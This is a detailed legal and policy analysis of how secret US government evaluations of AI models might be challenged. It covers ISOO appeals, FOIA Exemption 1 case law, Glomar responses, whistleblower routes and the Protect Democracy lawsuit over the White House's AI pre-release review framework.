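ISOO and the panel are both operating in 2026. ISOO issued notices throughout the year, the latest on November 4, and the panel released records in March and August. But the panel has a large backlog. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

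The following figures are for fiscal year 2024. ISOO has since released its report for 2025.

| Declassification review appeals, fiscal 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New appeals | 34 |
| Appeals decided | 14 |
| Appeals withdrawn or closed for not meeting the requirements | 44 |
| Appeals pending | About 1,200 |
| Documents in the decided appeals | 33 |
| Declassified in full | 20 |
| Declassified in part | 6 |
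| Kept classified | 7 |

At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than 80 years to rule on the appeals already waiting. Even if it also kept closing 44 a year without a ruling, clearing them would take about 20 years, assuming no new appeals. The 2026 notice might speed this up by sending neglected cases back to agencies and using one decision to resolve several appeals, but it could also just move the delay from the panel to the agencies.

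The panel declassified at least part of 26 of the 33 documents (79%), which suggests that a persistent requester has a good chance of getting something. It does not mean that officials wrongly classify 79% of secrets, because the documents came from disputes that people thought worth pursuing for years, and LLRX found that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. Many of the records were also old. One appeal concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961, and an official could have been right to classify those papers at the time even though they are harmless now.

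In fiscal 2024, ISOO inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents from five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common was a missing list of sources, which makes a marking harder to check but does not show that the information should have been public. ISOO also examined nine classification guides from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. A guide for AI evaluations with those defects could lead to the same wrong marking on hundreds of reports.

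The 2024 report has no government-wide total for formal challenges that agencies settled themselves, so it cannot show how often staff object to a marking or how often they win. Its figures also don't separate out AI findings.

People inside or outside the government can also complain directly to ISOO about a classification. If its director decides that an agency classified information in violation of the order, he may require the agency to declassify it, although the agency can appeal to the president. This could be the quickest route for someone who has good evidence that a finding was classified for a forbidden purpose but can't see the finding itself. But ISOO has no deadline for deciding a complaint, and its director depends on the executive branch for his job, because the Archivist appoints him with the president's approval.

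### Releasing a properly classified finding in the public interest

Section 3.1(d) of the order allows officials to declassify some information that still meets every condition for classification. They should do so in "exceptional cases" where the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. The agency's head, or the senior official in charge of its classification program, decides whether it does.

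Suppose a model finds a way to shut down a widely used hospital ventilator. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so no patch is coming, and the government cannot identify every hospital that owns the machine. Disclosing the flaw would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave hospitals unaware of the danger. The agency's head could name the machine and tell hospitals to disconnect it from their networks, while keeping secret how the attack works.

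The order makes this decision "an exercise of discretion" and gives no one a right to have a judge review it. It also presumes that information meeting the standards for classification needs continued protection. But the order requires staff to refer such questions to the senior officials, so a requester or challenger should raise section 3.1(d) explicitly and explain who would benefit from the information. This argument should follow any argument that disclosure would do no damage, because the agency must declassify, without weighing the public interest, any finding that does not meet the standards for classification.

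### Sanctions for improper classification

Under section 5.5, officials and contractors are subject to sanctions if they knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information, or keep it classified, in violation of the order. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and can include loss of access to classified information. A supervisor must at least promptly remove the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error in applying the standards.

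This rule is quite strict on paper, since officials can be punished for negligence, but the agency that benefited from the secrecy usually has to punish its own staff. ISOO can report a violation to the agency's leaders, but it cannot dismiss or suspend the agency's employees. ISOO's 2024 report describes many deficiencies but records no sanction against an official for overclassifying. One agency's training for derivative classifiers lacked some of the required material on the purposes for which classification is forbidden.

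The best-known attempt to obtain sanctions also involved the NSA. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, complained about the classification of an email that prosecutors had used in their case against Thomas Drake, a former NSA official. Leonard had read the email as an expert for Drake's defense and thought nothing in it met the standards for classification. ISOO rejected his complaint in 2012. If someone with his experience could not get an official punished, an outside critic of a secret AI assessment is unlikely to succeed without an internal document showing why the official classified the assessment.

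### Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general at agencies with original classification authority to evaluate their agency's practices at least twice, by September 2013 and September 2016. Those deadlines have passed, so the Act does not require a review of the process that Executive Order 14409 created. Inspectors general can still investigate on their own initiative or at Congress's request, and can read the classified file and recommend a change, but they cannot declassify the agency's finding. The secretaries of defense, the treasury and homeland security can each stop certain investigations by their inspectors general on national-security grounds, though Congress must be told.

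A committee could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to check whether the three departments wrote a proper classification guide and treated flattering and embarrassing results alike. An audit could find a pattern that no single challenge would reveal. The office has a legal right to agency records, but the president can block it from suing for records of some intelligence activities.

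An employee reporting a classified finding has to be careful about who receives it. CAISI staff can take evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious public danger to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. The law also protects them if they give Congress classified information of this kind, but only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. An NSA assessment would not qualify, because the NSA is part of the intelligence community.

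NSA employees and contractors have a separate channel under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets them report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can include a serious violation of an executive order, but it must relate to an intelligence activity. Testing a commercial AI model may not count as an intelligence activity, even when the NSA does the testing. Other provisions forbid retaliation for a wider range of reports to inspectors general, so an employee should get advice on which law applies before disclosing anything.

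Employees of AI companies have weaker protection. The main statute protecting contractors' employees who report wrongdoing excludes work for intelligence agencies, and it may not cover employees of companies in the voluntary framework, since those companies may not be contractors.

### What Congress can obtain and publish

Members of Congress do not need security clearances to receive classified information, although their staff do. A committee can ask for a briefing on an AI finding or for the finding itself, and its majority can usually issue a subpoena if the agency refuses. But members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing may be unable to discuss it in public. They should also ask for an unclassified summary, the name of the classifying official, the classification category, the expected damage and the declassification date. An agency that has followed Obama's order should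 have most of these answers ready.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting. The Senate intelligence committee can also vote to release classified information it holds, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide whether to release it. The House has a similar rule. A committee would be unlikely to start a dispute with the president over a benchmark score, but it might do so over evidence that officials had hidden a serious failure.

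A congressional committee can take a less confrontational route through the Public Interest Declassification Board, which can advise the president on records the committee wants declassified. Its recommendations do not bind the president. The president chooses five of the board's nine members, and congressional leaders choose the other four. In its report for 2025, the board told Congress that it was handling requests for review from both chambers (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026).

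In their known questions about CAISI in 2026, Senator Budd and other members of Congress mainly asked why it had stopped publishing. An agency can answer that without revealing whether it has classified anything. It would be more useful to ask whether each unpublished assessment is classified and, if not, what legal ground the agency has for withholding it.

A bill can require testing without requiring anyone to publish the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program. It would also require the department to report to Congress, which would not by itself make the findings public. Many statutes require an agency to submit a report "in unclassified form" but allow it to add a classified annex. That wording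 does not require the agency to post the report on its website. To guarantee public findings, a bill would have to require publication by a fixed date and limit what the agency could move into the annex.

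## How courts review a claim that findings are classified

If an agency refuses to release a secret AI evaluation, the requester can sue under FOIA and ask a judge to order its release. The agency then has to prove that the record is exempt. Exemption 1 covers information that an executive order allows to be kept secret in the interest of national defense or foreign policy, and that is "in fact properly classified" under that order. The Department of Justice accepts in its guide to the exemption that an agency cannot withhold information merely because an official could have classified it.

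Under *Lesar v. United States Department of Justice* (1980), a classification must meet both substantive and procedural requirements. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case, and its rulings matter most here because any requester may sue in Washington. On substance, the agency must show that the finding fits one of the executive order's categories and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. On procedure, it must show that an authorised official made the decision and followed the rules on marking. Judges apply the executive order that was in force when the official acted, so a new order would not normally change the test for findings already classified.

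Courts have also ruled on what it means for the government to control information. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit decided that the government controlled what Guantánamo detainees had said in custody, because it alone had authority over access to the records (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). That reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI company's own test results, since the company keeps a copy and can normally show it to anyone.

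### *EPA v. Mink* and the 1974 amendments

Judges once had almost no power to review a claim that a record was classified. In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress sought documents about a nuclear test that the government planned to conduct under Amchitka Island in Alaska. An appeals court told the trial judge to read the classified documents and see whether he could separate any harmless parts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). It held that a record was exempt from disclosure if officials had classified it by the proper procedure, and that judges had no need to look at it. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but observed that Congress had left no way to question a decision to classify, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt". Under *Mink*, an agency could have withheld an AI test score by showing that an authorized official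 had properly classified it.

Congress changed the law the following year, largely in response to *Mink*, according to another version of the Department of Justice's guide. Judges now have to decide the question afresh ("de novo"), and they may read the records privately ("in camera"). President Ford vetoed the bill, objecting that judges lacked expertise in national security, and proposed requiring them to uphold any classification with a reasonable basis. Congress overrode his veto. But the committee also wrote in its report on the bill that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn account of why a record is classified, and courts have relied on that phrase so heavily that the test they now apply looks rather like the one Ford proposed.

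### How the agency proves its case

An agency usually defends a classification without showing the record to anyone outside the government. An official with classification authority signs a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that describes the record, names its category in section 1.4 of Obama's order and explains the damage expected from disclosure. If the explanation is itself secret, the agency can give the judge a second, classified declaration that the requester's lawyers don't see.

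The agency normally also files a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. According to a decision summary in Operation Clambake's *Scientology Court Files*, the agency must use a single complete document to describe each withheld record or deletion, state the exemption and explain why it applies. The index need not include details that would reveal the secret. For an assessment of an AI model, a useful entry would give the date, length and classification level, specify whether the record contains scores, transcripts or test questions, and explain separately why each needs protection. An entry that read only "Document 4, assessment of AI model, Exemption 1" would give a judge very little information.

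A judge can rule for the agency on the declaration alone. In *Lesar*, the D.C. Circuit required the agency to describe the information in reasonable detail and show logically that it falls within the exemption, with no contrary evidence or signs of bad faith that call the descriptions into question. Later decisions shortened this test to whether the agency's justification is "logical or plausible". The D.C. Circuit used that wording in *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), about records on a murdered Colombian politician, and in *Larson v. Department of State* (2009), about records on past violence in Guatemala. In *Larson*, it did not require the CIA to answer questions about whether the passage of time had reduced the need for secrecy. The Department of Justice's guide quotes the same court as saying that "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion".

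Procedural mistakes seldom decide a case. In *Lesar*, Justice Department staff had classified some papers months late because nobody had told them the rule, and the court excused this as an "atypical slip-up". An official with classification authority can also review the record during the lawsuit and certify that it now qualifies for classification, which cures many earlier defects. In the D.C. Circuit's *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. United States Department of Defense* (2013), the CIA had not identified the person who first classified its pictures of Osama bin Laden's body. The court let the agency keep the pictures secret because a later review had removed any doubt about their classification.

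Some mistakes in classifying a record are more serious. In *Halperin v. Department of State* (1977), the official who classified the record did not know the governing standards, and the appeals court sent the case back for the judge to read the document. In 2004 a court in Virginia refused to rule for the Defense Intelligence Agency because its declaration did not name an official with authority to classify at the Secret level. The 2004 case is useful to anyone challenging a marking by CAISI, where apparently nobody has original classification authority.

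A judge who is uneasy about a declaration can read the withheld record privately without first finding that the agency acted in bad faith. The Reporters Committee advises requesters to keep the number of documents small and to explain why the public needs them. One court read a report to Congress on intelligence collection partly because it was short. In another case, the D.C. Circuit thought private inspection especially appropriate because the requester wanted to learn whether the CIA had obstructed the investigation of President Kennedy's assassination. A requester who asks for the final assessment of one named model is therefore more likely to get a judge to read it than one who asks for every transcript.

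A judge who reads the record still has limited power. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Justice* (2012), the trial judge had offered to let the government replace secret passages in two legal memos with a neutral phrase. Both sides objected, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed that FOIA does not let a judge make an agency create a new document. A judge could therefore order an agency to release an existing table of model scores, but not to write an unclassified summary of a secret test.

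### Arguments for and against deference

Officials who handle intelligence every day can see connections that a judge cannot. A detail that looks harmless may complete what a foreign agency has spent years piecing together. Any prediction of damage is partly speculative, so a judge who demanded conclusive proof could get it only after the damage had occurred. A mistaken order to release a secret also cannot be undone, while a requester who loses can try again later.

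But Congress asked judges to decide afresh, which is hard to do by checking whether the agency's account is plausible. The official who signs the declaration works for the agency that wants secrecy, and the requester has to argue about a document that only the agency has read. Judges also have reason to doubt such declarations. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in the Washington Post in 1989 that he had never seen a trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. He thought officials who classified documents were mainly worried about embarrassment.

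The argument from expertise is strong when an AI finding reveals which attacks the NSA can detect. It is weaker for a commercial model's score, because companies, universities and Britain's AI Security Institute measure the same things, and their staff can judge what an attacker would learn as well as an intelligence officer can. But courts have not drawn this distinction. In a 2018 case, a requester pointed out that similar information was already on the internet, but the judge believed the State Department's official instead.

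Several decisions would help a government lawyer defending secret AI results. In 2005 a court let the Transportation Department withhold test data on machines that detect explosives, including minimum detection rates and false-alarm rates, because the data would expose weaknesses in airport security. In 2017 another court let the FBI withhold the price and seller of a tool it had bought for breaking into phones. The airport data are similar to results showing whether an AI model can evade the government's security software, but less similar to a score on a public hacking benchmark, which does not describe any government defense.

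The damage can also come from how other people react to a disclosure. In 2014 the Second Circuit let the government withhold images of Mohammed al-Qahtani, a detainee at Guantánamo, because extremists could use them as propaganda to incite violence. An official might make a similar argument about an AI finding, such as that revealing a model's failure would encourage America's enemies. That argument would justify hiding almost any government failure, so a judge would be right to demand evidence that connects the finding to a specific threat.

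### What happens when requesters allege an improper motive

Requesters have often argued, but rarely successfully, that officials classified something to hide wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment, which section 1.7(a) of Obama's order forbids. Courts have decided most of these cases based on a lack of evidence, or on whether the information needs protection anyway.

*Lesar* is one of the oldest of these cases. James Lesar, a lawyer, wanted the Justice Department's reviews of how the FBI had treated Martin Luther King. The department's own report had concluded that surveillance of King began as a legitimate security investigation and turned into a campaign "to discredit and to neutralize" him. Lesar argued that summaries of the surveillance could not concern national defense and must relate only to the harassment.

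The D.C. Circuit accepted that the FBI had gone beyond its lawful purpose but still ruled for the government, because an FBI agent had sworn that the summaries would reveal an intelligence source and Lesar had no concrete evidence to the contrary. The court did not rule on whether officials had classified the papers for a forbidden purpose. Nixon's executive order applied, and it did not yet mention concealing violations of law.

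Lesar could prove that the FBI had behaved badly towards King, but not that officials had classified the later reviews to hide it. Someone challenging a secret AI report would have the same problem. Proof that an agency botched a test and approved a dangerous model would show that it had something to hide, but an email in which the classifying official worried about news coverage would be much better evidence of the motive for classifying the report.

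Judges have dismissed weaker allegations quickly. In *Canning v. Department of Justice* (1994), a requester claimed that the FBI was hiding a potentially improper investigation of a French citizen. The judge found no credible evidence for the claim and noted that the FBI had released enough information to let people speculate about the investigation. In *Billington v. Department of Justice* (1998), another judge rejected "unsubstantiated accusations" about an FBI campaign of dirty tricks, and a claim that the bureau had used classification to spare itself and a foreign government embarrassment. An AI agency that publishes its mistakes while withholding a technique would be similarly well placed to rebut such allegations.

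The clearest ruling on mixed motives is *American Center for Law and Justice v. Department of State* (2018). A trial judge in Washington held that even if parts of a record were embarrassing to the department, Exemption 1 would still cover them, because the information was properly classified "independent of any desire to avoid embarrassment", a phrase he quoted from *Wilson v. Department of Justice* (1991). On this view, information that meets the order's test stays secret whatever the official's motive. The government can meet this standard more easily than one that depended on whether the official would have classified a more flattering finding, because the agency has to defend only the need for secrecy.

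The rule is sensible when release would be dangerous, but it is harder to reconcile with the order's wording, which forbids classification for these purposes "in no case", or with FOIA's requirement that information be properly classified. If an improper purpose never affects the result of a lawsuit, the first three bans in section 1.7(a) add nothing to the damage test in court. The 2018 decision does not bind other trial judges, and the two best-known appeals on the subject left the question open.

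The first of those appeals was *ACLU v. Department of Defense* (2011). The American Civil Liberties Union wanted full transcripts of hearings for 14 Guantánamo detainees, from which the government had removed everything about their capture, detention and interrogation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The ACLU argued that officials were concealing violations of law and avoiding embarrassment. The government had described five kinds of damage from disclosure, and the ACLU disputed only one, the risk that terrorists would use the material as propaganda. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the claim about motive because the other four kinds of damage were enough to justify secrecy. It also held that the trial judge could reasonably decline to read the records, according to FindLaw's *ACLU v. U.S. Dept. of Defense* (2011).

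A requester who suspects concealment should therefore contest every kind of damage the agency describes. To withhold a model's score, the agency might claim that releasing it would help hackers, reveal secret test methods and upset an ally. If the requester leaves even one of those claims unanswered, evidence of a cover-up will probably achieve little.

The second appeal, decided by the Second Circuit in 2012, also concerned records of CIA waterboarding. After President Obama banned waterboarding and called it torture, the ACLU argued that it could no longer count as an "intelligence method". The U.S. government (2011) argued in its brief that "Alleged Illegality Is Not a Bar to Classification". The ACLU (2011) conceded that illegality does not defeat an otherwise valid exemption, and argued only that the CIA's charter, which forbids the agency to break the law, excluded waterboarding from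 the protected category.

The court ruled for the government on the waterboarding records under Exemption 3, without deciding whether Exemption 1 also covered them. It thought that a FOIA case was the wrong place to decide whether an interrogation method was legal, partly because the next administration may consider unlawful a method that the current one considers lawful. The court noted in a footnote that CIA Director Leon Panetta had sworn that the agency was not withholding the records to suppress evidence of unlawful conduct, and it presumed that he was acting in good faith. It did not rule on what would happen if a requester could prove bad faith.

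Proof of an improper motive could still help by removing the presumption of good faith, which would make a judge much more likely to read the record. If the record turns out to be harmless, the classification fails for lack of damage, and the judge need not decide what the ban on forbidden purposes adds. In the bin Laden case, the trial judge suggested that a procedural violation could matter more if it showed that an official had classified something to conceal a crime. A missing signature might then be worth pursuing, at least alongside other evidence.

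The timing of a classification decision is less useful in court than it is to an outside reviewer. Agencies may classify a record after someone requests it, and a judge has held that the State Department did not have to explain why it acted when it did or what had changed.

### Cases the government lost

The Department of Justice's *History of Exemption 1 Disclosure Orders* (1995) lists 18 cases since 1979 in which a court ordered, or a magistrate recommended, the release of classified information. In ten of them, a later ruling undid at least part of the result. These six show why orders to release information survive or fail:

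| Case and year of the release order | Why the trial judge ordered release | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *Carlisle Tire & Rubber v. Customs Service* (1979) | Parts of four documents had appeared in the Federal Register, and a fifth had become public by mistake | The agency did not appeal |
| *Abbotts v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984) | Similar information was already public | The appeals court reversed the order |
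| *Powell v. Department of Justice* (1985) | The agency's declarations did not deal with the records | Higher courts refused to delay release, so the requester got them |
| *Donovan v. FBI* (1986) | The FBI described the records poorly and gave an unconvincing account of the harm | The appeals court agreed, but the requester gave up the records in a settlement |
| *Lawyers Committee for Human Rights v. INS* (1989) | Some documents were already public, and others described talks with journalists | The judge upheld the agency's other deletions after reading new declarations |
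| *Bowers v. Department of Justice* (1990) | The judge gave little weight to the FBI's account of the harm | The appeals court reversed the order |

Agencies tend to lose when they explain too little or try to withhold something they have already published. Judges who replace the agency's estimate of the danger with their own tend to be overruled. An agency that loses because of a poor declaration can often write a better one, so a requester who wins at first may get only a longer explanation instead of the findings.

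More recent cases fit this pattern. In *Cable News Network v. FBI* (2019), a case about memos that FBI Director James Comey wrote after talking to President Trump, Judge James Boasberg refused to let the FBI use Exemption 1 for some of its deletions. The bureau had asserted that releasing the deleted words would harm foreign relations but had not explained how. He held that an agency must offer a logical or plausible rationale, and that simply calling the harm plausible is not enough. In *Rosenberg v. Department of Defense* (2018), another judge upheld many deletions but found that officials had improperly classified descriptions of how detainees reacted to news of being moved.

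*Cable News Network* may be the best precedent for someone seeking an AI score if the agency's official asserts damage in a declaration without explaining it. The agency will probably win if the official explains that the score would reveal an attack that no federal security product can stop.

### When the government has already disclosed the information

An agency cannot use Exemption 1 for information that the government has officially acknowledged. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The earlier disclosure must be at least as specific as the information the requester wants, must match it, and must have become public through an official and documented act. The requester has to identify the earlier disclosure.

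Courts insist on an official disclosure because an adversary can learn something from confirmation that it would not learn from rumours. In 1984 Judge June Green ordered the release of 15 documents about covert operations in Nicaragua because senior officials and members of Congress had already discussed the operations publicly. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1984) quotes her view that "publicly known information" could not reasonably be expected to damage national security. She changed her mind after an appeals court told her to read the government's classified declaration.

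The D.C. Circuit's *Abbotts v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985) is especially relevant to the threshold for covered frontier models. The commission was withholding information about how nuclear plants should protect themselves against terrorists. Outsiders had published estimates of the size of attack that plants had to withstand, but the court thought that having even an accurate estimate was different from knowing the commission's official figure. Likewise, the NSA would not have to confirm its threshold because an AI company had guessed it correctly.

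The Second Circuit has applied the matching rule less strictly. In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), it ordered the release of much of a legal memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. Officials had defended the legality of such killings in speeches and had released a paper with similar reasoning. The court pointed out that if a match had to be exact, requesters could get only information they already had.

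One agency's disclosure does not usually bind another. In *Knight First Amendment Institute v. CIA* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that a State Department spokesman's comments about the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi did not count as an acknowledgment by the intelligence agencies. A president's statement can bind the agencies below him, but only if it is specific. The Second Circuit ruled in 2020 that President Trump's remarks about an alleged covert program in Syria had not declassified records of the program. Similarly, a president's online claim that a new model "can hack anything" would not require the NSA to release its test results.

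Applied to AI, these rules would probably produce the following results:

| What is already public | What the requester wants | Would official acknowledgment require release? |
|---|---|---|
| A score in a company's system card | The NSA's score for the same model | No, because the company is not part of the government |
| A British score for Mythos Preview | An unpublished CAISI score on the same test | No, because another government published it and the two scores may differ |
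| The score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 | CAISI's internal record of that score | Yes |
| The same published score | The transcripts behind it | No, because they are more specific |
| The same published score | An NSA memo that repeats it | Probably not, because CAISI is in a different department |

The first two results look odd, since anyone can read the system card or the British report. But a requester who loses on official acknowledgment can still argue that the government cannot plausibly explain what damage disclosure would do. If the NSA's score matches the company's, the NSA would have to explain what harm confirming it could do. This argument is stronger than official acknowledgment, but it is far from certain to succeed because judges who defer to officials may accept a weak explanation.

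A classification claim is also harder to assess when an ally has already disclosed the finding. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2022, in the state secrets case about a suspected CIA prison in Poland. European judges and journalists had already written about the prison, but the Court accepted that confirmation from people who had worked for the CIA could damage America's relations with foreign intelligence services. That reasoning depends on the ally wanting secrecy. If Britain's AI Security Institute has published a result itself, an American official can hardly claim that confirming it would betray Britain's trust, though a secret American contribution to the test might still need protection.

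### Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist

Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has a record. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to justify that response publicly, in as much detail as it could, before the judge considered any secret explanation.

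An agency may give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, only if their existence or absence is itself exempt information. The agency does not have to provide a Vaughn index, since listing the records would reveal that they exist. Judges apply the same "logical or plausible" standard. In *Weberman v. NSA*, a trial judge ordered the NSA to confirm or deny that it had a document, but an appeals court reversed the order. The NSA then won with a classified declaration.

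A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, can fail if the government has already officially acknowledged that they exist. In *Wolf*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the CIA's Glomar response except for records that the agency's director had described to Congress in 1948. The CIA had to admit having those records but could still claim exemptions for their contents.

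The CIA also lost a Glomar case about drone strikes. It had argued that admitting it had any records would reveal whether it was involved or interested in the strikes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Central Intelligence Agency*. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2013, President Obama and senior officials had publicly discussed the strikes, and the court no longer found it logical or plausible that the CIA might have no interest in them. The agency then had to justify withholding the records themselves, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit let the government keep the disputed records secret.

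The NSA could not plausibly refuse to say whether it has any records about testing AI models, because Executive Order 14409 publicly requires it to help run a classified benchmarking process and to set a threshold. The agency would have a better argument for refusing if someone asked about one unreleased model. Confirming that it had an assessment could reveal that the model exists, that the developer had asked for a ruling, or that the model might be powerful enough to be covered. The first reason no longer applies once the company announces the model.

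A company's statement in a system card that "the US government tested this model" would not stop the NSA from giving a Glomar response, because the government did not make the statement. But it would make some explanations for that response much less believable, especially a claim that the NSA was protecting the company's secret. CAISI could not give a Glomar response about Kimi K3, since it published its evaluation jointly with the British institute. The NSA still might, because CAISI's report does not show whether the NSA ran a test of its own.

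A requester can reduce the risk of a Glomar response by asking first for records whose existence the government has already acknowledged. For an American model, the requester could ask CAISI for the records behind a score in its report on GLM-5.2, and separately ask the NSA for the rules of its benchmarking process. The NSA is more likely to refuse to answer a request that asks only whether it has secretly tested an unannounced model.

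## The lawsuit over the White House framework for reviewing AI models

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, case 26-3064 in the federal district court in Washington, concerns the rules of the government's AI reviews. The disputed records are the framework under which the White House reviews models before release, a draft order that bears on its legal basis, and lists of the "trusted partners" who may use a model early. The case can settle whether officials may keep these rules secret and what they have to prove first. Because none of the disputed records is an evaluation finding, the case can't settle whether a model's score or a transcript may be classified, though someone seeking such findings could learn from how the judge treats the government's claims.

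By early November 2026, no judge appeared to have ruled on any of the exemptions, leaving only the plaintiff's allegations and the government's claims.

### Requests to four agencies

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit whose stated mission is to keep American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. On August 7, 2026, it sent a records request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three concern the framework: its complete text, the companies taking part or considered for it, and its legal authority. The other three cover the equivalent records about GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy also asked any agency that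 could not separate the secret parts of a document from the rest to say what proportion was secret and how it was spread through the text.

It also asked the agencies to move its requests up the queue. FOIA allows this when the requester's main activity is informing the public and there is an urgent need to inform people about something the government is doing. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records". Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests, which partly supports this explanation, but the office received only 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110.

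Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government runs a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced AI and that it is doubtful the regime is voluntary. As an example, it describes how in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. At first, only partners whose names the government did not publish regained access to one of the models, Mythos 5.

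The same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court for a preliminary injunction ordering the agencies to search properly and produce the records before September 30. The law that protects companies sharing cyber information was due to expire then, and the organisation argued that Congress should know how GOLD EAGLE worked before renewing it. It conceded that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, but cited judges who had ordered agencies to hurry before the end of a census or an impeachment trial. The September deadline became less important once Congress extended the law to December. Protect Democracy also argued that each new model could pass through the review under rules that outsiders would see too late to influence, a concern that did not depend on the deadline.

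An injunction of this kind would have decided how quickly the agencies had to answer, not whether the records were exempt. The two sides seem to have agreed on a way forward instead. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions an agreement in September, and a joint report to the court on September 15 narrowed the request to four categories:

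- the framework's text
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programs

The narrowed list no longer includes the names of all developers that took part in the framework or that officials considered for it. Public accounts of the October reply do not describe any records the agencies released in September.

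### What is known about the framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else.

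Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described it to Axios. Protect Democracy summarised their account for the court. The framework covers only closed-source models, which the developer does not release for others to download and run, and only those with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It apparently defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out a 30-day review. During that time, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have restricted access.

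This account is second-hand, and the final text may differ. If it is right, the framework is demanding for companies that join, because developers normally keep testing and correcting a model in the last month before release. Much of the document also appears to be procedure that companies must understand to comply.

### The October reply

On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The following table relies on the most detailed account of the office's letter and Vaughn index, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article from a small news site.

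| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Government's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | A Word document |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of authorities between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| 28 messages to AI labs, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Emails and one Commerce letter identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model |

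The government relied on the 2015 cyber information-sharing law for Exemption 3. It claimed privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice under Exemption 5, but Bot Mutiny does not report which privilege it claimed for which record. Because any one exemption is enough to withhold a passage it covers, Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three exemptions claimed for the framework to obtain the whole document.

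Exemption 3 looks like the weakest of them. The 2015 law protects threat indicators and defensive measures that outsiders share with the government, but officials wrote the framework. The government might argue that some passages describe defenses a company suggested, but that would justify withholding only those passages.

### When officials classified the framework

Protect Democracy takes the unnamed White House official's August 3 remark to Axios, about not having to "broadcast" unclassified things, as an acknowledgment that the framework was unclassified. That is the natural reading, but the official spoke only of "things". Four days later, The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reported that the framework would "remain classified", but it was summarising Axios' reporting and may have used "classified" loosely to mean secret.

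If an official had properly classified the document by July 31, the company representatives who saw it on August 4 would have needed security clearances. They may have had them, since large technology companies employ some cleared staff. The government could support this version of events with a marked copy from July and a list of who attended. It would also have to explain the August 3 remark, perhaps by showing that it referred to other material.

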